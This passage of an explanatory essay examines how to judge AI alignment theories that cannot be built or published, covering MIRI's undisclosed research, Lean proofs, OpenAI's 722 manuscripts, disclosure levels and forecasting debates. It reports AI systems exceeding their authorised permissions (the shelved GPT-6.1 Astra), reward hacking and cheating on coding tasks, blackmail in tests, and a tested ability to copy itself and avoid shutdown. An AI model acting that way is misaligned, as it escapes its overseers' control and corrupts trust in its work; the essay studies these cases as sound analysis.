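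His argument fits some kinds of understanding better than others. Soares was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment, and MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) compares interval arithmetic with probability theory. Computers normally round their results, and the errors can build up unnoticed. A program using interval arithmetic instead keeps a lower and an upper bound for every number. For a number between 2 and 3, it gives a square root between 1.414 and 1.733. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing the method would not help anyone build a more powerful AI. Probability theory, by contrast, was central to the discovery of machine learning, though it can't sort pictures of cats by itself. MIRI thought an insight about alignment could turn out to be like either one, and that it was very hard to tell which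 in advance.

When someone withholds a theory because it would make AI more capable, a trusted person can still check that claim in private. MadHatter, for example, withheld an account of the human brain as too dangerous to publish. If the account was accurate enough to be dangerous, MadHatter could probably have used it to make a small network learn something unusually well, and shown the result to one outsider without explaining the method.

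Soares also mentions feats that would demonstrate real understanding. One is to write by hand a small program that does part of what only trained networks can do now. Another is to identify strange flaws in an AI system before anyone finds them by trial and error. The second is especially useful to a cautious claimant, since correctly predicting that a chatbot will fail on a certain kind of question reveals little about how to build a better one.

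### MIRI's undisclosed research

In 2018 MIRI announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless staff explicitly decided to release them. In 2017 it had started looking for a foundation for AI to replace gradient descent, one designed to be transparent from the beginning.

MIRI was concerned about helping others build more powerful AI, but it also wanted to save the time researchers spent explaining half-formed ideas. It reported that researchers had been shying away from ideas that might be unsafe to publish. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Some of their fears later looked "paranoid or silly", but the new policy let them explore an idea before assessing its danger.

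MIRI expected substantial drawbacks. Recruiting would be harder, outside scientists would give less feedback, and donors would have trouble judging whether the work deserved support. It conceded that people currently had to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

The same announcement said that nobody involved expected the research to end soon. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) quoted Soares saying that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope for it to keep it as their main work. Soares did not know whether it had failed because they carried it out badly, because the problem was too hard, or because the underlying theory was flawed. He still had some hope for the theory.

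Critics of such policies worry that secrecy protects weak ideas. Navaie warns that an exception for dangerous information can become "a cover for selective opacity" unless somebody has to justify it. MIRI doesn't seem to have acted in bad faith, since it listed the drawbacks beforehand and announced the failure itself. But its secrecy had some of the effect critics fear. For two years outsiders couldn't tell whether the project was promising, and afterwards they couldn't help work out which of Soares's three explanations was right. Another group could now spend years on the same approach without knowing that MIRI had tried it.

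A claim that a method is too dangerous to publish in full is more credible when little is withheld. A researcher might withhold one step but publish the problem the method solves, the test it passed and a date for reconsidering the decision to withhold that step. A researcher who withholds all of this has probably not worked out which part is dangerous.

### What a person with little money can test

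Engineers estimate the computing needed to train a language model with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. Suppose a rented graphics processor costs $3 an hour and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is realistic for Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022. The rule then gives these minimum costs.

| Job | Processor time | Cost |
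|---|---|---|
| Train a network with 10 million parameters on 200 million tokens | 30 seconds | 3 cents |
| Retrain an open model with 70 billion parameters on 10 million tokens | 3 hours | $9 |
| Train a network with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens | 83 hours | $250 |
| Train GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens | 25 years | $660,000 |

Real projects cost several times as much because small networks leave much of the processor idle, large ones need several processors at once, and researchers have to repeat their runs. By 2025, the largest training runs had used over a thousand times as much computing as GPT-3 did in 2020, by outside estimates. At the same price, such a run would cost more than $600 million, which only a few companies and governments can afford.

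Someone with a theory about how networks learn can therefore rarely say that it is too expensive to test. Margit Solberg's test on sums uses networks of 1 million and 10 million parameters, which she could train for the price of a lunch. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, have also made many claims about chatbots affordable to test. Researchers used one of them, Llama-3.3-70B, to reproduce emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had first reported mainly in a closed model. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to the company's best ChatGPT models. This helps people who want to question a model, but a chat window doesn't let them inspect its parameters or change how it learns.

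Some claims depend on scale. If an effect appears only in the largest models, or only after months of training on long tasks, a lone author can't produce it, and demanding a system like ChatGPT from them is nearly worthless as a test. The claimant should still be able to say at what size the effect will appear and what results to expect from smaller models. It also helps to ask what they would do with $250. Claimants who are really short of money usually have an experiment in mind and can write it down for a better-equipped group to run, while those using money as an excuse tend to ask for a laboratory without saying what its staff would do first.

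### Theories about systems that do not exist yet

A theory may be about AI systems far more capable than any that exist, for example about how they would behave once they could take power from their makers. Nobody can build such a system to settle the question, and nobody should try. (People also disagree about how much present systems reveal about future ones.)

A theory about extreme conditions often has small consequences in ordinary ones. Soares uses the example of Newton's mechanics, which would give wrong results for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The only signs of this were slight anomalies, such as the one in Mercury's orbit that had misled Le Verrier. Einstein's theory implied that the orbit should turn about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory allowed, which matched existing measurements. Someone with a theory of future AI can likewise look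 in present systems for a small effect that other theories don't predict.

The claimant should also say what future systems will have that present ones lack. "It applies to systems that can work for a month without supervision" is a useful answer because people will notice when such systems arrive. If those systems don't show the predicted behaviour and the claimant then says something else is missing, the claimant is making excuses.

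MIRI partly met this standard in 2018. It admitted that its new algorithms would not be sorting cat pictures any time soon, but said it had ideas about which short-term feats would indicate progress. A public list of those feats would have given donors something to check in 2020 while revealing little about the method.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Sometimes a developer builds a system but decides not to release it. OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved the release in September. In *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters (2026) attributed the decision to internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

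An AI agent can do its job well and still exceed its permission. Asked to fix a fault in a program, it might succeed by logging in to someone else's computer without authorization. Such a model is evidence that its developer can make models capable, but also evidence against any claim that the developer can keep them within bounds. Someone who applied the build test without saying which claim they were testing could count the same model as a success or a failure.

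The decision is also more credible than most refusals because OpenAI gave up a planned product launch, whereas a claimant with no working system gives up nothing by refusing to release one. Outsiders still have to trust the company's account of its tests, and a company with a disappointing model might prefer to call it dangerous. An independent evaluator with access to the model could test whether it was actually dangerous.

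### Machine-checked proofs

If a claim is mathematical and the claimant has a good reason not to build a system, the best substitute is a proof that a computer can check. The usual tool is Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians write out every step of a proof so that a small, well-tested program can verify it. Readers can rerun the check themselves without having to trust the claimant or follow the argument.

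A proof in Lean can still mislead. The word "sorry" makes Lean accept a step without proof, so a careful reader searches for it first. In August 2026 OpenAI published Lean proofs of ten mathematical results, and Quartz (2026) reported that none of them contained the word. A claimant can also add an axiom that assumes what the proof should establish, or prove a formal statement that differs from the one announced. For example, Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. A formula containing a subtraction may therefore mean something different in Lean from what it means on paper, and somebody who knows both the subject and Lean has to compare the two versions. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) discusses how far the guarantee from a Lean proof extends.

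Proof checking has a serious limitation for theories of alignment. Someone might prove that an agent will always maximise a certain quantity and define an "aligned" agent as one that does so. Lean can verify the proof, but not that the quantity is what people want.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results, and each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Mathematicians can check these proofs without access to the model.

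In September, OpenAI had said only that a model had solved more than 100 open problems, and some mathematicians complained that they couldn't verify this without the proofs. After publishing the work, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error in one argument, and corrected 14 others. It said it had found the problems in an internal audit. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a company representative said that about half the results had gone out without full verification.

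About 42 per cent of the collection's main results have formal versions in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), which counts the manuscripts left after the withdrawals. Specialists have to read the prose for the rest, and it can be difficult to follow. In an article relayed by 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read a manuscript on a problem he had long found interesting. He said it was so unclear that he would have rejected it at once if a journal had sent it to him for review.

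A formal check doesn't show that a result is new, either. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that listing a problem as "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed. The model was useful as a search tool, but it hadn't discovered the solutions itself.

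One advantage of proofs over experiments is that a valid proof is valid however many failed attempts came before it, whereas a network that passes a test once in twenty attempts may have been lucky. The failures matter only to someone judging the model. Simon Willison (2026) pointed out in his blog note *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that OpenAI's August announcement didn't say how many problems the model had tried without success. For the October release, the company gave a figure of roughly 4,000 problems. If each family answers one of them, the model produced something OpenAI considered worth publishing for about 9 per cent of them.

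Readers can't learn from a proof how the claimant found it. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used. OpenAI published estimates of the computing but, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, did not disclose the prompts or the model's name. Without the prompts, outsiders can't tell how much people helped the model. A claimant who used a theory of reasoning to build such a model would have excellent evidence that the model could do mathematics, but would still need an ablation to show that the theory was responsible.

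### Confidential review and Navaie's disclosure levels

A claimant who can't publish can show the work in confidence to an expert whom the reader trusts. The expert can check claims that no proof can establish, such as that a program learns unusually fast. The expert's word is weaker evidence than a proof because everyone else has to rely on one person's competence and honesty. A claimant can also abuse the process by choosing a friend, by showing the work to ten experts and naming only the one who liked it, or by describing a polite reply as an endorsement. It is safer if the reader chooses the expert and the expert publishes a short statement whatever the outcome. A useful statement might be, "I supplied the data, and the program learned from half the usual number of examples, but I did not see the method."

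Navaie's code of conduct for safety research sets out four ways to release sensitive work.

| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | The code, data, tests and overall results, as far as the law allows |
| L1, public with redactions | The same material without dangerous details, such as the wording of an attack, and with a recorded reason for the redactions |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to approved outsiders who agree to conditions |
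| L3, delayed release | A public notice that the work exists and why it is restricted, then the work itself once the risk has fallen |

Navaie wants researchers to separate the evidence for a claim from the means of reproducing a dangerous capability. He compares this to the drug industry, where companies keep their manufacturing processes secret but publish their trial plans and the side effects they find. Someone who found a way to make any chatbot ignore its safeguards could publish the failure rates at L1 and give the attack only to approved testers at L2.

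The researchers don't decide alone what to withhold. Under the code, a committee that includes an unaffiliated safety reviewer and an outside expert must record who could misuse the material, how much harm is likely, whether redaction would be enough, which level applies, and when to review the decision. The members sign their names to a public log entry. Anyone can challenge the restriction, and at least half the members of the committee that hears the challenge must be new.

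A retired engineer with a theory can't convene a committee, but she can write half a page answering the questions one would ask. A vague answer about misuse suggests that the danger is an excuse for not building the system. MIRI's policy had something like L2, since it left open the option of sharing findings with other careful groups. It had no equivalent of the public log, so outsiders couldn't tell how much MIRI was withholding or when it would reconsider.

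### A smaller result in the same line

If the full system is too dangerous or expensive to build, the claimant can publish something smaller that relies on the same idea. MIRI did this before it adopted its policy. Ordinary probability theory treats a perfect reasoner as already certain of every mathematical truth, so it offers little guidance on whether an unproved statement is true. MIRI's logical induction assigns sensible probabilities to such statements and improves them over time. MIRI said the procedure was neither useful to working AI researchers nor meant to be, but others could read the proofs and confirm that MIRI could solve a problem of the kind it claimed to understand.

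A smaller result proves that the claimant can do one thing, and the reader has to judge how closely that result is connected to the theory. A competent programmer with a worthless theory of consciousness can still write a good program for sorting photographs. The reader can therefore ask the claimant to explain, before producing the result, which step depends on the theory and what would go wrong without it.

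### Forecasts and bets

Forecasts cost almost nothing and reveal little about a method. A single correct one is weak evidence, but a series adds up. Suppose a theory gives each of ten events a 90 per cent chance, well-informed people without the theory give each a 50 per cent chance, and the events are independent. If nine of them happen, the likelihood ratio is

(0.9 / 0.5)⁹ × (0.1 / 0.5) ≈ 40

That would raise an estimate of 2 per cent to about 45.

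The calculation assumes that the reader knew about this forecaster beforehand, and didn't hear of them only because they were the luckiest of many. Forecasters can also pick easy questions, use vague words, or delete their mistakes. A bet discourages careless forecasts if the stake is large enough that losing it would matter. But a forecaster can quietly bet the other way with someone else, or accept a small loss in exchange for publicity.

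A forecast is more useful to outsiders when it predicts something they will observe anyway, such as a flaw in a chatbot that another company is about to release. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) announced that MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant would take over from Soares in predicting how much progress the organisation would make in each research area that year. Such forecasts help an organisation learn how well it judges its own work, but outsiders get less from them because they can't grade progress on research they haven't seen.

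### Fixing a date without revealing the claim

Even a forecast may reveal too much. Seventeenth-century scientists sometimes avoided this by publishing an anagram. In 1676 Robert Hooke printed the letters "ceiiinosssttuv", and two years later he rearranged them into *ut tensio, sic vis*, the law that a spring's force grows in proportion to its stretch. An anagram may have more than one solution, though. Johannes Kepler unscrambled Galileo's anagram about Saturn into a message about two moons of Mars.

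A cryptographic hash does the same job without the ambiguity. The claimant runs a document through a public procedure such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into 256 ones and zeros, and posts the result somewhere that records the date. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the document. When the claimant later releases the document, anyone can hash it again and check that the results match. Changing a single comma produces a completely different hash, and finding two documents with the same hash would take around 2¹²⁸ attempts. A very short document needs some random characters added before hashing, because otherwise a reader could hash "yes" and "no" and see which matches.

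A hash is the weakest of these substitutes because it proves only that the document existed by a certain date. Its main use is to settle who had an idea first, or to show that a prediction came before the result. It is easy to abuse, since a claimant can post hashes of a thousand different predictions and later reveal only the one that came true. A claimant can prevent this by stating at the start how many documents there are and setting a date for opening all of them. For published work, Navaie similarly recommends that researchers post a list of hashes for their main files, so that auditors can tell whether the code or data has changed since its release.

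## Judging a theory by argument alone

An argument can sometimes settle the matter even when the person making it has no system, smaller result or forecast. Suppose Margit Solberg's coherence rule checks that the network gives the same answer to 3 + 5 as to 5 + 3, and the same total however it groups a longer sum. A network that always answers zero passes both checks, and so does one that multiplies instead of adding. Paul Iyer could work this out on paper. He would have refuted the idea that coherence alone can teach arithmetic, but not Solberg's narrower claim, because her network is also given some sums with the correct answers.

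Argument can also rule out a whole class of programs. Inventors have occasionally announced programs that shorten every file without losing any information. There are eight possible files of three bits (ones and zeros), but only seven shorter files, counting the empty one. A program that shortened all eight would have to turn at least two of them into the same file, and nobody could tell which one to restore. The same holds for any length *n*, because there are 2ⁿ files of *n* bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. A reader can therefore reject any such claim without running the program.

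People can even reason about machines that don't exist yet. When Turing proved his theorem about whether programs stop, nobody had built a general-purpose electronic computer, but the theorem holds for every computer built since.

These arguments work because everyone agrees on what a sum, a file or a program is, and can check each step. People who argue about very capable AI systems don't yet agree on what a goal or an agent is.

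### The rocket analogy

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for developing theory before building in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a fictional dialogue that his institute, MIRI, published. It is set in a world where people have aeroplanes and simple rockets but haven't discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute (also MIRI), worries that a rocket aimed at the Moon won't get there. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks the pilot can keep the Moon in view and steer. He asks why Beth doesn't test fins with aircraft engineers instead of studying imaginary cannons.

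Beth wants to know how fast a cannon would have to fire a ball to make it circle the Earth for ever, if the Earth were a perfect sphere without air. Newton's physics gives the answer in a few lines. A ball falls about 4.9 metres in its first second, and the Earth's surface curves away by 4.9 metres over a distance of 7.9 kilometres. A ball travelling at 7.9 kilometres per second therefore falls just as fast as the ground curves away, and never lands:

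speed = √(gravity × radius of the Earth) = √(9.8 × 6,370,000) ≈ 7,900 metres per second

Beth knows that nobody will reach the Moon with a cannon. But she is alarmed that nobody in her world can solve this problem, because anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find it easy.

MIRI was working on simplified problems of the same kind. One was how an AI that designs its successor could be sure the successor would share its goals. Another was how to reason about unproved mathematical statements, which MIRI tackled with logical induction. *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory* gives an earlier version of the analogy. It distinguishes choosing a goal, which is like picking a landing site on the Moon, from alignment, which is like getting the rocket there.

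Beth has good reason to insist on mathematics, because the rocket designs people show her are too vague for anyone to prove wrong. They bring huge flowcharts of gears and rudders, and whenever she explains how such a rocket might miss the Moon, they reply that theirs won't. She asks for a simplified design that is exact enough for a critic to find a flaw and the designer to fix it. The same request helps with any theory written in prose. Iyer could find the gap in Solberg's rule only after somebody had specified what the rule checks.

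The dialogue is less convincing as a reason to trust MIRI's theories. Readers know that Newton was right, so they side with Beth from the start, but nobody knows whether the mathematics MIRI was looking for exists. Someone with a worthless theory could write the same dialogue. MadHatter, for example, could have cast a critic as Alfonso and told him not to connect ethicophysics so directly to chatbots.

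Newton also had more evidence than Beth seems to have. He could check his theory against the Moon, the planets and the tides more than 250 years before anyone launched a rocket into space.

Theory was also not enough for the people who built Moon rockets. NASA had Newton's laws and electronic computers when it began its Ranger programme of uncrewed probes, but the first six missions, from 1961 to 1964, all failed. Its engineers corrected the faults, and the seventh probe sent back thousands of photographs. *The Rocket Alignment Problem, Part 2* (Zvi, 2023) discusses a SpaceX rocket that blew up before reaching orbit. As far as Zvi knew, nobody was hurt, and the company could try again after repairing the launch pad.

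MIRI's case for developing the theory first depends on AI developers not getting another try, because a powerful enough system could stop them from correcting it. The dialogue leaves this premise out, as commenters pointed out. Without that premise, LeCun could accept everything Beth believes about the Moon and still compare AI to the telescope and the steam engine, which people built and improved before they had the theory.

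Beth also sets a very high standard. She thinks a plan that only seems like it might work has almost no chance of reaching the Moon, and a thoroughly understood plan has perhaps an 85 per cent chance in the best conditions. By that standard, training chatbots on people's preferences should have failed, since nobody had a rigorous theory of why it would work, yet it made them more helpful and easier to control. But Beth warns Alfonso that steering fins may stop working once a rocket gets high enough, and today's training methods might fail in the same way in more capable systems.

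### An eight-week argument about AI risk

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute made an unusually careful attempt to settle a dispute by argument. It had found a large gap between experts and general forecasters in a 2022 tournament and wanted to know what caused it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 11 sceptics were two experts in the field and nine superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The 11 concerned participants were all experts. Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and members of the effective altruism movement had suggested them.

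The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

| Group | Median estimate before | Median estimate after |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate, expressed as odds, was about 330 times the sceptical group's at the start and about 210 times at the end. Many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A peer-reviewed account of the study, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), later appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

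The institute had recruited participants because they disagreed strongly, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people. The study shows that long and careful argument can leave confident people's views almost unchanged. Someone without a settled opinion might have learned more from the same eight weeks.

The concerned group was more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor way to forecast. Such arguments can produce huge disagreements. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to happen in turn. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, provided the earlier ones have happened, puts the risk at 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. Someone who gives each a chance of one in three puts it at about 0.14 per cent. Their estimates for each step differ by a factor of only 2.4, but their conclusions are about as far apart as those of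 the two groups. If the second person became certain of one step, their estimate of the risk would rise only to 0.41 per cent.

The same calculation can also support the concerned group, who thought that survival requires many things to go right. If it requires six, each with an 80 per cent chance, the chance of survival is 26 per cent and the risk of disaster is 74 per cent. A reader who compared the summaries said that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left this point out. Before they multiply any probabilities, the two sides have to decide whether it is disaster or survival that requires many things to happen.

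The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics wanted demonstrations more than theory, and the concerned group would worry less if years passed without such a finding. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would, on average, narrow the 22.7-point gap between the two groups by only about 1.2 points.

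The discussion did help locate the disagreement. Both groups thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Further debate would be more useful if it addressed why these dates are four centuries apart rather than whether powerful AI is possible.

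### How older predictions turned out

People often cite reward hacking, or cheating to earn a high score, as a danger that researchers foresaw by reasoning. Four years before ChatGPT, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gave exploiting a simulator bug as an example of behaviour that AI designers had to prevent. By 2025, reward hacking was a familiar problem in commercial models. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, list Claude 3.7 Sonnet's frequent cheating on coding tasks among their evidence.

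But the people who issued those warnings had already seen examples. A commenter on *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) found one in a 1998 paper about a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. The researchers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near the start. In 2004, a Lego robot that was rewarded for staying on a track learned to go forwards along a straight section and then reverse over it.

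An experiment had exposed the fault in one simulation, and argument then explained it in a way that also covered cases nobody had tried. If the rider gains a point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away, it earns points each time it rides in a circle. If it also loses a point for every metre it moves away, a full circle earns zero, because it ends as far from the goal as it began. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that extra rewards balanced in this way never change which behaviour is best, which showed how to avoid the fault in any task of that type.

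Another expectation seems to have fared worse, though its supporters and critics disagree about what it was. Many readers of the older alignment literature concluded that human wishes were so complicated that getting an AI to act on them would take enormous effort. In a LessWrong discussion, one of them recalled thinking in 2019 that behaviour as good as GPT-4's might require major advances in theory. Training on human preferences turned out to be enough for everyday requests. Defenders of the older arguments reply that they never doubted a clever machine would understand what people want, only that it would care.

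Nobody can settle that quarrel by rereading the old texts, because their writers did not specify how a chatbot as capable as GPT-4 would behave. A prediction recorded at the time would have settled it, even a crude one like "such a system will follow the wording of requests and ignore their purpose".

### Persuasive arguments and sound ones

An argument can persuade people without being sound, and AI systems can now produce persuasive arguments easily. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 typed conversations. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again.

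Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's views about 8 points more than a chat on an unrelated subject did. AI systems shifted them about 13 points more than the unrelated chat, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and been paid to prepare. Forty-three of the debaters later returned to study and practise against the AI that had beaten them, but they were still about 4 points behind. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

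The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the experimenters made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. These limits reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted how far people moved better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up.

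Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on the participants who returned had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' influence was too small to detect.

These participants were members of the public discussing policy, with nobody there to argue the other side. A mathematician with a week to check a proof is much better protected, but someone reading a stranger's theory of the mind is usually closer to the participants' position. A long list of points in the theory's favour should therefore impress that reader very little. It is safer to find the claim the rest depend on, check it, and show it to somebody who disagrees. The findings are also a reason to ask a claimant for two sentences instead of ten pages.

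### What chatbots show about alignment theories

Since ChatGPT appeared, people have argued about whether the good behaviour of chatbots counts against older warnings about AI. Ruthenis (2023) argued in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that it hardly does. In his view, the warnings concern systems that understand the world as people do and plan towards goals, but with more processing power and different values, while studies of chatbots examine whatever present training methods produce. He compared relying on such studies to studying gorillas' brains to learn how to beat a human in a debate on moral philosophy.

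Ruthenis agreed that chatbots weren't secretly plotting. He took this as evidence that they lacked general intelligence, not that general intelligence was safe. He thought developers could safely make the models a thousand times larger using the training methods of the time, but that such models would never make great scientific discoveries. He feared that a developer used to thinking of language models as safe would remove this limit with a small design change and not notice that the models were no longer safe.

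His claim about discoveries looks weaker since OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results. He could reply, correctly, that companies have changed their training methods since 2023, but he should then say whether they have made the change he feared. When asked in the comments what would change his mind, he described an AI that notices an unsolved mathematical problem while writing software, develops the theory it needs, and finishes a working program. AI systems would have to do this routinely in most fields. The test is demanding, but other people can check whether a system has passed it.

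One reader objected that AI no smarter than people could still transform research if it was cheap and worked a hundred times as fast. Such a system might also be unable to plan much while computing a single word, in which case it would have to plan in written notes that people could read. The reader also thought researchers could learn a good deal from model organisms, even if they learned little from ordinary chatbots. Ruthenis conceded that his title might be inaccurate, but mostly stood by it.

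Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, presented both sides in a dialogue. Simplicia, the optimist, tells GPT-4 to play an obsessive pizza chef, and it objects to her turning off its oven for a week, but when she tells it to obey, it does. She concludes that the model can reason about goals without a drive to protect itself. Doomimir, the pessimist, replies that it is only playing a role and would claim to be a cat just as readily.

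They also disagree about what evolution implies for AI. Doomimir thinks it is a bad sign that natural selection favoured leaving descendants but produced people who care about many other things. Simplicia points out that people still eat, make friends and tell stories, as their distant ancestors did. Her comparison suits a model that learns by imitating examples, and his suits one that learns by earning rewards. Chatbots learn in both ways, so neither comparison is decisive, but his becomes more relevant as companies train their models more heavily on rewards.

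In a reply to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, Barnett and colleagues say they think the pessimists have protected their theory from all evidence. Barnett and colleagues founded the AI company Mechanize, and they admit that critics say their work endangers the world. In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares count blackmail by Claude and antisemitic posts by Grok as signs of "alien drives", but treat friendly behaviour as weak evidence because companies train chatbots to appear friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are familiar human behaviour. They compare the suspicion of friendly chatbots to suspecting that a colleague who brings cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

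Under Bayes's rule, Yudkowsky and Soares can't count bad behaviour as evidence for the theory without counting its absence as evidence against it. Suppose a reader thinks the theory is as likely to be true as false, and that the chance of blackmail in a certain test is 30 per cent if the theory is true and 10 per cent if it is false. Blackmail would raise the reader's estimate that the theory is true to 75 per cent, and its absence would lower the estimate to about 44 per cent. But friendly conversations are strong evidence against the theory only if they would be unlikely if the theory were true, and a model trained to seem friendly will usually seem friendly whatever its goals are.

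Several commenters defended the pessimists. One argued that a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness would be dangerous enough, so it hardly matters whether its drives are alien. Another complained that critics demand experiments and then dismiss them as artificial. The essay's objection that the rocket dialogue leaves out a premise is harder to answer. Barnett and colleagues expect AI systems to pass through many intermediate levels of power, as companies like Microsoft do, which would give developers time to find and correct problems. People can check this prediction about the pace of change as AI develops.

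The pessimists' best reply is that two theories can make the same predictions for years and then start to differ. Bertrand Russell's example was a chicken whose farmer feeds it every day and eventually wrings its neck. "The farmer is kind" and "the farmer is fattening me" both predict daily feeding, so even years of feeding don't help the chicken choose between them. It would learn more by finding out what happened to the older chickens.

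In another LessWrong argument, a pessimist similarly expected AI to "look great, until it explodes", and thought that present observations favoured neither side. An opponent answered that a theory that makes definite predictions should be preferred to one compatible with anything before the explosion. If ten independent observations each had an 80 per cent chance under the optimist's theory and a 50 per cent chance under the pessimist's, together they would favour the optimist's by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1. If each had an 80 per cent chance under both theories, they would favour neither.

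A third participant compared this to judging a theory of Go by a game of chess. Present AI might fall outside the scope of a theory about much more powerful systems, so its behaviour shouldn't count against the theory. The participant accepted that correct predictions about present AI shouldn't count in the theory's favour either. A pessimist who takes this position can't cite reward hacking and blackmail as confirmation, and has to rely on the argument alone.

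Pessimists who want more than that can name the point where the theories diverge. One pessimist expected training on human preferences to fail in systems that pursue goals independently, understand their own situation well and reason in ways people can't inspect. Coding agents have since moved closer to that description. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved, slightly supports the pessimists because it exceeded its permission, but they predicted much worse.

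### Combining argument with the build test

| | Argument | Build test |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Mostly the reader's time | From a few cents of computing to hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Speed | An afternoon to find a contradiction, but sometimes decades to settle a premise | Minutes for a small network, months or years for a large system |
| Who can judge | People who know the subject well enough to check each step | Anyone, if the result is easy to see; experts, if the question is why it works |
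| Typical error | Accepting a false or vague premise because the case is persuasive | Crediting the theory with what data, scale or engineering achieved |
| Reach | Anything people can describe precisely, including future systems | Systems that people can afford and safely build, under the conditions they test |

A sensible rule is to look for a contradiction first, since that takes only an afternoon, and then use the argument to choose what to build. The claimant writes the argument as numbered steps, and each side gives every step a probability, assuming the earlier steps are true. They then test the step where their probabilities differ most, if someone can do so safely and affordably.

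For example, two people might disagree about the danger of reward hacking. Their invented estimates are as follows.

| Step | Believer | Doubter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model learns to cheat in training | 90% | 80% |
| 2. Learning to cheat makes it misbehave in other ways | 70% | 10% |
| 3. It hides the misbehaviour from testers | 50% | 30% |
| All three | 32% | 2.4% |

The believer and the doubter disagree mostly about step 2, not about whether a model would hide its misbehaviour. Researchers can test step 2 by training one model on tasks that allow cheating and another on tasks that don't, then comparing how they behave elsewhere. If the cheating model behaves worse and the doubter raises step 2 to 50 per cent, the doubter's total becomes 12 per cent, and the gap between their totals shrinks from thirteenfold to less than threefold. If the cheating model behaves normally and the believer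 lowers step 2 to 20 per cent, the believer's total falls to 9 per cent.

If the two of them can't test step 3 for models much more capable than today's, they should report that part of their estimate separately, say that it rests on argument alone, and name the first system that would let them check it.
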